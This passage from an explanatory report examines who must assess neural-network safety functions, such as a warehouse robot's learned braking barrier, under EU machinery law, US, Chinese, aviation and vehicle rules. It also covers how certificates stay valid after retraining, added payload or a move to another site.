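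The EU's AI Act, adopted a year later, shows how legislators can explicitly include frozen networks. Under its definition of AI, a system *may* adapt after deployment. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that adaptation is not required, so an image-recognition network trained once and never changed can still count as AI. The Machinery Regulation contains no such clarification.

The closest it comes is a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start, which excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The braking robot's frozen network can't learn any more, but it is debatable whether anyone programmed it, since training produced the rule it follows. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, places such software at one end of a scale. At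 the other end is software that can learn and whose functions nobody has fully specified. Many gradations are possible in between, including a frozen barrier function.

The regulation's wording slightly favours Launer and Karrasch's reading, but its purpose favours Intertek's. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on topics such as cybersecurity and vibration. The drafting group for AI safety functions had still not agreed on its text in October.

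Even a finished chapter would not settle the matter. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records that the Commission confirmed the guide is purely supportive and non-binding. During a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide says. Courts would also follow the legal text on "self-evolving".

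IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations found the meaning of items 5 and 6 unclear and asked the Commission not to apply them until at least 24 months after the guide had clarified them. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025, arguing that a delay would itself increase uncertainty and that assessment by a notified body is crucial for such machines. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason, and now ask only for a delay to the cybersecurity rules.

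### The notified bodies' own guidance

Notified bodies coordinate their work through a committee, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, which publishes short answers to common questions. Notified bodies use these answers as general guidance. The collection for the new regulation is *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

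According to Sheet 00.513, a notified body should assess only the machine's embedded system with self-evolving behaviour under item 6. For the braking robot, the notified body would assess the learned barrier function and the software around it, and the manufacturer would assess the chassis, battery and emergency stop.

This division doesn't clearly cover the brakes. They are not part of the learned system, but the proof assumes a certain deceleration, and the sheet doesn't specify who must check that the brakes achieve it. A careful notified body would ask for the brake measurements and make the minimum deceleration a condition of its certificate.

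Sheet 00.518 covers certificates that a notified body issues before the regulation applies. A type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years from the day of issue, but the manufacturer can't use it until 20 January 2027. One issued on 1 December 2026 would therefore be unusable for its first seven weeks and expire by 1 December 2031.

Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the new regulation since January 2024, but it is unclear how many are designated for items 5 and 6. The coordination committee has specialised groups for woodworking machines, presses, refuse trucks and safety components, among others, but in February 2026 it had none for AI. A temporary working group prepared the two sheets on items 5 and 6. A manufacturer should check that a notified body's designation covers the relevant item, because experience with other machinery, such as circular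 saws, is of little use in assessing these items.

A notified body that lacks the mathematical skill could subcontract part of the work. Under the regulation's recitals, subcontractors should meet the same requirements as the notified body. A university group could then check the proof of the barrier condition, provided it hadn't helped design the robot.

### How machinery left the AI Act's direct application

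The AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, including duties on risk management, training data, human oversight and robustness. Gorenflos López gives two conditions for AI in a machine to be high-risk. The AI must be a safety component or itself a product covered by the machinery rules, and those rules must require a third-party assessment. The dispute over "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. If a frozen barrier function needs no notified body under the Machinery Regulation, it doesn't meet the second condition.

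Manufacturers of high-risk machines would originally have had to comply directly with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, which exempts machinery from the direct application of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028.

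VDMA warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution might cause even more confusion. It supported moving machinery to Section B, but recommended keeping the original rules if lawmakers couldn't agree on a real simplification. The final version spares manufacturers from following two laws at once. But for about 18 months, from January 2027 to August 2028, a notified body may have to assess a learned safety function before the specific requirements for AI apply.

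The change removes most of the basis for sheet 00.514, which the notified bodies' committee approved in June 2025. The sheet says that notified bodies for machinery may check high-risk systems against the AI Act's requirements if they meet the Act's rules on independence and competence. It relies on Article 43(3) of the Act, which concerns products in Section A. Machinery is now in Section B, so notified bodies can no longer use that article to check a robot's barrier function.

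The sheet's other conclusion, that a notified body for machinery does not need a separate designation under the AI Act, still holds. The body's power to assess the barrier function comes from the Machinery Regulation alone. Once the delegated acts apply, the AI requirements will be part of Annex III, and the body will check them along with the annex's other requirements.

### A robot sold in February 2027

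Suppose a manufacturer sells the braking robot in February 2027 with a frozen learned barrier function and no scanner. The barrier function is then certainly a safety function, and who must assess the robot depends on whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

| | If frozen networks count | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Part A, item 6 | Not listed |
| Procedure | Type-examination, full quality assurance or unit verification | Internal production control by the manufacturer |
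| Who assesses the barrier function | A notified body | The manufacturer |
| Marking | CE and the notified body's number | CE only |
| One-year log of safety decisions | Required | Not required |
| New AI requirements, by August 2028 | Apply to robots first supplied after they take effect | Do not apply |

A robot in the right-hand column can reach the market before any outsider has seen the proof. A national authority could ask for it later, perhaps after an accident. The essential requirements about errors in the control logic are the same in both columns, so the manufacturer needs equally good evidence in either case that the barrier function is valid.

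Wrongly choosing self-assessment is riskier for the manufacturer than hiring a notified body unnecessarily. If the manufacturer assesses the robot itself and an authority later adopts Intertek's reading, the robot will have been sold without a compulsory assessment. The manufacturer would have to correct this, withdraw the robot from sale or recall it, and a customer with a hundred of them might have to stop work. If the manufacturer hires a notified body unnecessarily, it loses money and time. The regulation prescribes self-assessment for unlisted products, so the notified body's number beside the CE marking might then be a formal error, but removing it would be much easier than recalling the robots. A cautious manufacturer should therefore use a notified body, if it can find one with the right designation.

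The manufacturer could also avoid the question by adding a safety-rated scanner and a conventional speed limiter, and giving the learned barrier function no credit in the risk assessment. The robot would then have no learned safety function, and the manufacturer wouldn't need a notified body for the barrier function under either reading. This is probably the cheapest solution for a wheeled robot, but it doesn't help a humanoid that would fall over if a scanner cut its power.

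If item 5 doesn't cover frozen networks, a frozen barrier function sold on its own might still fall under Part B, which includes "logic units to ensure safety functions". A small safety computer with the network installed could be such a unit. Software alone probably isn't, because Annex II, the regulation's list of safety components, lists logic units and software separately. The same network might therefore need a notified body only when it is sold installed on a safety computer.

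### What the assessor would measure it against

A notified body can check a conventional safety function against a harmonised standard clause by clause. In April 2026 the European Commission was still reviewing about 670 standards from the old directive for use under the new regulation. It planned to add restrictions to standards that don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. So even if the Commission lists a standard for safety-related control systems in time, following it may not create a presumption that the learned part complies.

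Standards for the AI Act could fill the gap temporarily. Under the July 2026 changes, a high-risk system that follows the Act's harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III until machinery has its own standards. But in September 2025 Gorenflos López expected most of the AI Act standards, planned for the second half of 2026, to be at least a year late. They are therefore unlikely to help someone selling a robot in February 2027.

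The assessor would therefore have to apply Annex III directly. ISO 13849 and TR 5469 can help interpret it, but neither explains how to decide whether a particular proof or set of samples is good enough. The manufacturer doesn't have to follow either if its technical file shows another way to meet the requirements.

A sensible assessment of the braking robot would include a failure-rate calculation for the hardware, a proof of the barrier condition, and a check of the proof's assumptions against the robot and the warehouse.

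Another notified body might accept a holdout test instead of a proof. Coordination is supposed to prevent such differences, but the sheets on items 5 and 6 cover only what notified bodies assess and their powers, not how to test a network. Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fee, as the factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. EU member states designate and monitor notified bodies, but until there is a common test, a manufacturer with weak evidence can look for the body that requires the least evidence.

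## Who assesses robots elsewhere, and aircraft and road vehicles

A manufacturer that can't find a suitable notified body could sell the braking robot in the United States, where federal law doesn't require an outside assessment. If it put a learned barrier function into an airliner, a government agency would have to approve the design before an airline could carry passengers. We can compare these arrangements by asking who signs for the product, what standard it must meet, whether they sign before or after sale, and who checks the signer. Under the EU's machinery rules, the manufacturer signs before sale that the product meets Annex III, a notified body checks some products, and the member states monitor the notified bodies.

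### Robots in the United States

No federal agency has to approve an ordinary industrial robot before its manufacturer sells it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standards specific to robots, according to OSHA's *Robotics*, so its general rules on guarding machines and shutting off their energy during maintenance apply. Employers also have a general duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Some states run their own programmes, which can be stricter.

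If the braking robot hits a worker, OSHA therefore investigates the warehouse company. Control Design's *Educating OSHA compliance officers on robot safety* says that a citation requires that a standard or the general duty applied, that the employer violated it, and that employees were exposed to a hazard. The industry recognises that a moving robot can hit people, so a missing scanner would be an easy case. A small region of states in which the network is wrong would be much harder, because the employer knows the floor best but has no access to the weights and no reason to suspect a fault.

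OSHA also publishes a technical manual with a chapter on industrial robots. The chapter is not a rule, but Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* explains that the agency may use it to support a citation. The manual has separate advice for manufacturers, integrators and operators, although OSHA mainly has power over whichever of them employs the people at risk. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of home robots, but it doesn't generally approve products before sale either.

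Voluntary standards fill part of the gap. The main one is R15.06 from the trade association A3, whose 2025 edition adopts both parts of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard* reports that a third part followed, on the use of robot cells. The braking robot would come under a different standard, R15.08-1, which covers industrial mobile robots. The standards institute ANSI lists its 2020 text as reaffirmed in 2026. Customers can require either standard in a contract. OSHA lists R15.06 as guidance but states that it is not an OSHA regulation.

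B11.TR10, a 2020 technical report from the B11 series on machine safety, gives guidance on applying functional safety when AI protects people from a machine, according to StandICT.eu's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications*. It also covers how safety engineers and data scientists should communicate, since the data scientists may know little about machines. That would help with the braking robot, where one group knows the stopping distance and the other chooses the training data. But because the report is guidance, it doesn't set a criterion that a laboratory could use to pass or fail a learned barrier function.

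Private laboratories have one compulsory role, because OSHA requires much of the electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a laboratory that it recognises and audits. The approval mainly concerns fire and electric shock. A manufacturer can also pay a laboratory to assess a robot against UL 1740, the standard used to certify the SR-1 monitoring system, or UL 3100, which covers automated mobile platforms.

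UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, suits a learned barrier function better because it requires a *safety case*, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim for the braking robot would be that it doesn't touch anyone while moving, within the stated conditions. To support it, the manufacturer would argue that the barrier condition holds for 1.5 m/s² of braking, that the robot can always brake that hard, and that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. The proof supports only the first of these claims. UL 4600 lists many topics the safety case must address, including machine learning, but leaves the assessor to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

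### Robots in China

China is writing standards quickly but doesn't appear to require any certification specific to humanoid robots. In 2026 its market regulator approved six national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The perception standard is "recommended", which in China means voluntary, and is meant to make different robots' abilities easier to compare. The robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics helped draft it.

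A barrier function would belong under motion control, but a standard can set how accurately a robot should move without specifying who must prove that it avoids people.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and implementing them. The standards would cover areas including testing methods, applications and safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry's December consultation on mandatory standards is at an even earlier stage.

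Deployment is ahead of this schedule. According to Xinhua, a government initiative launched in June aims for regular use of robots in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. China's compulsory certification mark, CCC, covers listed product types and deals largely with hazards such as electric shock. A separate mark for robots, CR, is voluntary. A manufacturer could therefore put a humanoid with a learned barrier function into a Chinese factory before any of the six standards takes effect.

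### Aircraft approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the strictest of these arrangements. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once it finds that an aircraft's design meets the airworthiness standards. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer such as Boeing to carry out part of this work. The manufacturer's employees, called *authorized representatives*, then judge the design on the FAA's behalf, though the manufacturer still pays their salaries.

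The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Its MCAS software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Like a safety filter, MCAS acted without a command from the pilot and depended on a correct measurement. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The design of the 737 Max assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a test pilot took more than ten seconds in Boeing's own simulator test, and that Boeing withheld this result from the FAA. An error of this size would also invalidate a proof for a robot. If a remote supervisor needs ten seconds to stop a robot moving at 4 m/s, and the proof assumes four, the robot travels 24 m further than the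 proof allows.

The congressional investigation also found that authorized representatives had in some cases failed to pass on important information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change adequately. The investigators said the arrangement had an inherent conflict of interest.

However, the FAA's own officials were also at fault. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) describes the finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Replacing every company employee with a civil servant would not have prevented that. The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process,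 but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

The main argument for delegation is that the regulator doesn't have enough people. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better. Congress kept delegation but restricted it in December 2020. The FAA may not delegate safety findings on critical design features of airliners until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

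A regulator with few staff could likewise let company employees run the verifier on a learned barrier function and have its own engineers check the assumed walking speed, braking and response time.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation's software rules don't fit neural networks well. Under DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements, and for the most critical software they show that tests have exercised every decision in the code. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, so a handful of inputs can exercise all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which no engineer derived from a requirement.

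Testing alone can't make up for this. For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

The most studied example is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn aircraft of possible collisions and advise manoeuvres. Engineers divide possible encounters into a grid and calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice at each point. The aircraft stores the results in a table and gives the advice with the lowest penalty. In ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, an early table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers.

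In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks that imitate the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and returns a score for each of five options: no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

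Guy Katz and colleagues then built a verifier, Reluplex, and used it to check these networks in 2017. The networks must not output "no alert" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the requirement applied. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should output either "no alert" or another weak left. Reluplex found an encounter in which it output something else.

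The successful proofs cover only one piece of advice at a time. A network that always recommends a turn could recommend left, then right, then left again until the aircraft collide. A proof that they stay apart must cover the whole encounter, as the barrier condition does. In this respect, a learned barrier function is better for a regulator to check than an ordinary learned controller. The regulator would still have to accept an assumption that limits what the other pilot might do.

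Engineers from Airbus and French research institutes proposed a compromise in 2021. A verifier checks the networks region by region against the original table. The aircraft keeps the table for regions where the check fails and uses it there instead of the networks, so no network makes a decision in a region without a proof. The system still saves most of the memory.

The compromise is harder to apply to a barrier function. Suppose the braking robot uses its learned function in states where the verifier succeeds and the handwritten one elsewhere. The learned function might let the robot drive to a state from which the handwritten one can no longer stop it in time. The manufacturer would have to prove that every switch between the two functions is safe.

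The standardised ACAS Xu uses tables. For neural networks, the authorities have published plans and guidance but have been cautious about critical uses:

| Body | Position on learned components |
|---|---|
| EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Guidance in 2024 for AI that assists people or works in a team with them; a consultation on proposed specifications for AI trustworthiness opened in November 2025 |
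| FAA | A 2024 roadmap that separates AI that is frozen after training from AI that keeps learning, and favours starting with lower-risk uses |
| SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies | A joint process standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, still in draft in 2025; its first edition concentrates on networks trained beforehand with supervised learning |

The FAA's distinction avoids the EU Machinery Regulation's problem with "self-evolving", since a frozen barrier function is clearly on the frozen side. It is less certain whether the function's training counts as supervised learning under the joint standard. Supervised learning means training on examples with known answers. The safe and unsafe labels are such answers, but the penalty for violating the barrier condition comes from an equation.

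EASA's 2024 guidance also wouldn't fit well with a filter that overrides commands without supervision, because such a filter does more than assist or work with a person. Publishing the joint standard wouldn't be enough, since regulators also have to accept it as a way to meet their rules. Until they do, an applicant has to agree on the evidence with the authority for each project.

These rules apply to aircraft that need design approval. In the United States, the standard small-drone rules allow an operator to fly a drone under 55 pounds (25 kg) commercially without an airworthiness certificate. A quadrotor such as the one Bhave and Khound simulated could therefore use a learned barrier function that no authority had examined.

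### Road vehicles in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without government approval. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and forbids it to issue a certificate that reasonable care would show to be false. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and can investigate after the sale.

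Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable standards. On 3 September 2026, the day commercial service began in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) lists among the audit's questions how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards didn't apply. Zoox, which also makes robotaxis, had instead petitioned the agency and received approval in July, according to Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

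NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath, including one about a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla replied by the October deadline, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version contained only a sentence declaring the whole file confidential. The regulator can therefore check Tesla's answers, but other road users can't see the evidence.

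Even a flawless certificate would reveal little about a learned barrier function, because current federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises the first standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. A planned rulemaking listed by the Office of Management and Budget would seek comment on tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Running a verifier on a fixed network fits that description fairly well, but choosing the lowest grip the road might have does not, so a federal standard would probably have to prescribe that value.

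Congress may require safety cases first. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare one and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that manufacturers wouldn't have to submit them routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. NHTSA might then read a safety case only after something had gone wrong, much as it asked for Tesla's data only after service began. In June 2026, Holland & Knight (2026) still described the act as the leading bill on automated vehicles, but the House committee responsible for vehicle design had passed legislation without major provisions on them.

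### Approval before sale under UN rules

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. A UN forum on vehicle rules voted in June 2026 for the first global regulation on fully automated driving. The manufacturer must write a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, and monitor the vehicles on the road. An approval authority or the technical service it designates reviews the evidence and can ask for more tests.

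The draft doesn't prescribe a technology, which leaves room for a proof of the barrier condition. It also defines the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, and the road surface and weather assumed in a proof would officially belong among them. But its performance requirements are qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one requirement, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Authorities could therefore differ on the evidence they accept, as the EU's notified bodies can.

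The regulation is not in force yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) sets a later one. The text counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties took part in the vote and agreed unanimously, so that many objections seem unlikely.

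Once one of these countries approves a vehicle, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks. This avoids repeated work, but it also lets manufacturers choose the least demanding authority. The United States, Canada and China supported the same rules under a separate agreement that doesn't include mutual recognition. This doesn't automatically change US law, and according to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text.

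China's own mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its safety rules for humanoid robots are only voluntary.

### One company that answers for the driving

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to get government authorisation after ordinary type approval. To be authorised as self-driving, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

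Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company with general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This can be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to meet its obligations. It must keep the vehicle up to standard after authorisation and give the regulator safety information. Withholding or falsifying that information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. The duty to provide information is meant to prevent omissions like Boeing's failure to disclose a simulator result.

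One company might train a car's barrier function, a second make the brakes and a third assemble the car. If the brakes turn out weaker than the proof assumes, each could blame another. Under the act, the regulator holds the named entity responsible, so that entity has a strong reason to check that the brake figure and the proof agree. No company has that role for the braking robot once it is at work. The manufacturer, the integrator and the site operator each supply entries in the robot's claim, but nobody has to keep all the entries true.

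A single responsible company might not control everything, since a fleet operator, for example, decides how often to replace the tyres. For driverless services, the act adds a licensed operator with its own duties. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that a later version of the UN rules should also divide responsibilities between manufacturers and operators. The British government planned in 2025 to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

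### Where a learned barrier could get an assessment now

| Arrangement | Who signs | Standard | When | Who checks the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot, US | No signature required by federal law | General workplace rules; voluntary robot standards | OSHA acts after installation | OSHA inspects the employer |
| Humanoid, China | No robot-specific signature apparently required | Recommended standards from April 2027 | Not fixed | Nobody assigned |
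| Airliner, US | FAA, partly through company employees | Airworthiness standards | Before service | FAA, with audits by the inspector general |
| Road vehicle, US | Manufacturer | Federal vehicle standards | Before sale, without approval | NHTSA, usually afterwards |
| Automated vehicle, UN rules | Approval authority | Safety case and general requirements | Before sale, then monitoring | Other countries can challenge an approval |
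| Automated vehicle, UK | Government, with a named company responsible | Self-driving test and safety principles | Before use as self-driving, then monitoring | Parliament oversees ministers |

European vehicle approval is the best available model for certifying a learned barrier function. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already provides for the approval of fully automated vehicles, so the EU doesn't have to wait for the UN regulation. The manufacturer of a driverless shuttle could submit the proof that its barrier function is valid, the brake tests and the operating conditions together, and an authority would examine them before passengers boarded. The authority would have no common threshold for the evidence and would need someone who could check the proof. These rules don't cover warehouse robots.

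The UK scheme would add a company that has to keep the evidence up to date, but a manufacturer can't rely on the scheme until it is fully in force. Aviation has the most experience in questioning a manufacturer's assumptions but still has no established way to accept a neural network in a critical role. A learned barrier function would therefore probably have to start as an addition to a conventional system that keeps the aircraft safe without it.

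In the United States, a robot maker or carmaker could put a learned barrier function into service now because nobody has to examine it first. A robot maker that wanted an examination could write a safety case under UL 4600 and hire a laboratory to assess it. The laboratory would have to decide for itself how much proof is enough, and a competitor could sell a similar robot without paying for an assessment. Chinese humanoid makers could also arrange a private assessment, but so far the published standards contain no agreed safety test for the barrier function.

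## Keeping the certificate true after updates and changes

An assessor examines a robot in its condition on one day. Over the following years, the manufacturer may retrain the network, the brakes will wear, and the customer may move the robot to another building. Some changes invalidate the proof, while others require only a new measurement. Engineers can tell which by checking each change against the written claim.

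| Change | What to redo | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | The proof or sample test, and the check that the robot runs the verified network | Brake, sensor and site measurements |
| New verifier version or setting | The proof, if the old version had a relevant fault or the old setting was too loose | The network and all measurements |
| Heavier payload | The hard-braking test, and the proof if the robot brakes less than it assumes | Sensor and site measurements |
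| New tool | Measurements of the robot's outline and of what its sensors can see | Brake tests, if the weight is the same |
| Another site | Measurements of floor grip, slope, walking speed and robot traffic | The proof, if the new values are within its limits |
| Worn brakes or tyres | The hard-braking test, after a repair | The proof, once the robot again brakes as hard as it assumes |
| Learning during use | The proof after every update, unless someone has proved all permitted updates in advance | Brake, sensor and site measurements |

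New weights require a new proof even if the update is small. One weight can affect the output at many states, so retraining on near misses in one aisle can make the barrier function worse in another. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, warn that even harmless-looking updates can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses what it learned before.

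### Adding 40 kg

A 100 kg robot whose brakes supply 200 N of force slows at 200/100 = 2 m/s², and its original barrier function assumes this rate. An integrator then bolts a 40 kg arm onto it. The same force now slows 140 kg at only 1.43 m/s², so stopping from 4 m/s takes 5.6 m instead of 4 m. If nobody changes the software, the filter still starts full braking 4 m from a person, and the robot hits them at 2.1 m/s.

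A speed limit of about 3.4 m/s brings the stopping distance back to 4 m. That is enough for a scanner that always triggers at 4 m, but it doesn't correct the barrier function. At 3.4 m/s, a function based on a deceleration of 2 m/s² doesn't trigger braking until the person is 2.9 m away, and the robot still hits them at 1.8 m/s. The engineers also have to put the new deceleration into the function, which becomes $h = d - 0.35v^2$. If the function is a neural network, they have to retrain it and prove it again.

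They could instead make the robot's mass $m$ an input, with $F$ as the braking force:

$$h = d - \frac{m v^2}{2F}.$$

The verifier then has to cover every mass from 100 to 140 kg, and the robot has to weigh its load. Loading a parked robot doesn't change $h$, since the braking term is zero when $v = 0$.

If the manufacturer had cautiously assumed a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² because of a polished floor, the customer could have added 33 kg without affecting the proof. These figures apply when the brakes limit the deceleration. If the tyres slide first, extra weight hardly changes the deceleration because it also presses the tyres harder against the floor.

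### When an integrator becomes the manufacturer

The integrator who fitted the arm may have to assess the robot again. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change after sale is a *substantial modification* if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
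- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer. They must reassess the robot, using a notified body if its learned safety function falls under Part A of Annex I, and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. If the robot belongs to a larger installation, these duties can be limited to the machines whose safety the change affects. The duties apply to a warehouse company but not to a private person who modifies a robot for their own use.

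The arm meets the first two conditions if the manufacturer never planned for it. It also meets the third if the robot now needs a counterweight to keep it from tipping, or another scanner connected to its safety controls. If the only fix needed is a new number in the filter, it is unclear whether the arm meets the third condition, because this changes the safety control system but may not count as adding a protective device.

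According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the previous directive left national bodies, manufacturers and integrators to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment. The new definition of such changes is clearer, though more so for guards than for software. IBF Solutions reports that a subgroup is working on the definition for the European Commission's guide, but none of the four chapters approved in November 2026 covers it.

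An integrator can also become the manufacturer without making a substantial modification. An integrator that sells the robot under its own name counts as the manufacturer, as does a distributor that modifies a robot in a way that might affect compliance. An integrator that resells the robot with an arm attached therefore takes on a manufacturer's duties more easily than one the customer hires to attach it. An integrator that combines the robot with conveyors into an installation that works as a single machine is the manufacturer of that installation.

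The original manufacturer can prevent much of this uncertainty by planning for different loads. If it permits a 40 kg arm with a particular software setting in its instructions, and has proved the barrier function valid for that setting, fitting the arm is a planned change.

An integrator making an unplanned change may lack the evidence it needs. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to give technical documentation to the authorities on request, but not to give the network's weights or the proof to a company that wants to modify the robot. The integrator should secure access by contract before starting work, especially because it may also be liable if someone is hurt.

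Robots first supplied before 20 January 2027 fall under the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A company that substantially modifies one of these robots after that date probably has to meet the new rules, because the modification gives it a manufacturer's duties.

### Renewing a certificate

When a manufacturer updates its own design, it must tell the notified body that issued the type-examination certificate about every modification that may affect compliance, such as new weights for a safety function. The notified body must approve each modification in an addition to the certificate.

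Even if nothing changes, the certificate lasts at most five years. To renew it, the manufacturer must apply between 12 and 6 months before it expires. For example, if a notified body issues a certificate on 1 March 2027 that expires on 1 March 2032, the manufacturer must apply between 1 March and 1 September 2031. If the manufacturer misses this window, the notified body can still approve changes but can't extend the expiry date. If neither the robot nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests.

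The state of the art may well change for learned barrier functions. A notified body might accept sampling for a walking robot in 2027 because no verifier can handle its network. If verifiers can prove such networks by 2031, the notified body could reasonably ask for a proof. Notified bodies must also follow technical progress between renewals and decide whether it calls for further investigation.

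Renewal mainly affects future sales. If a notified body withdraws a certificate, the manufacturer must stop supplying robots of that type, but the regulation doesn't require a new examination of every robot already in use. A robot sold shortly before the certificate expires could work for another ten years without being examined again. A manufacturer that sells self-assessed robots has no certificate of this kind to renew. In either case, the manufacturer must act if it has reason to believe that a robot it has sold does not comply.

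### Approving a set of changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its network every month would need twelve additions to its certificate each year. Fully reassessing each update gives an outsider a chance to catch unexpected faults, but it is expensive and also delays corrections for known faults.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers another route for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the manufacturer to describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

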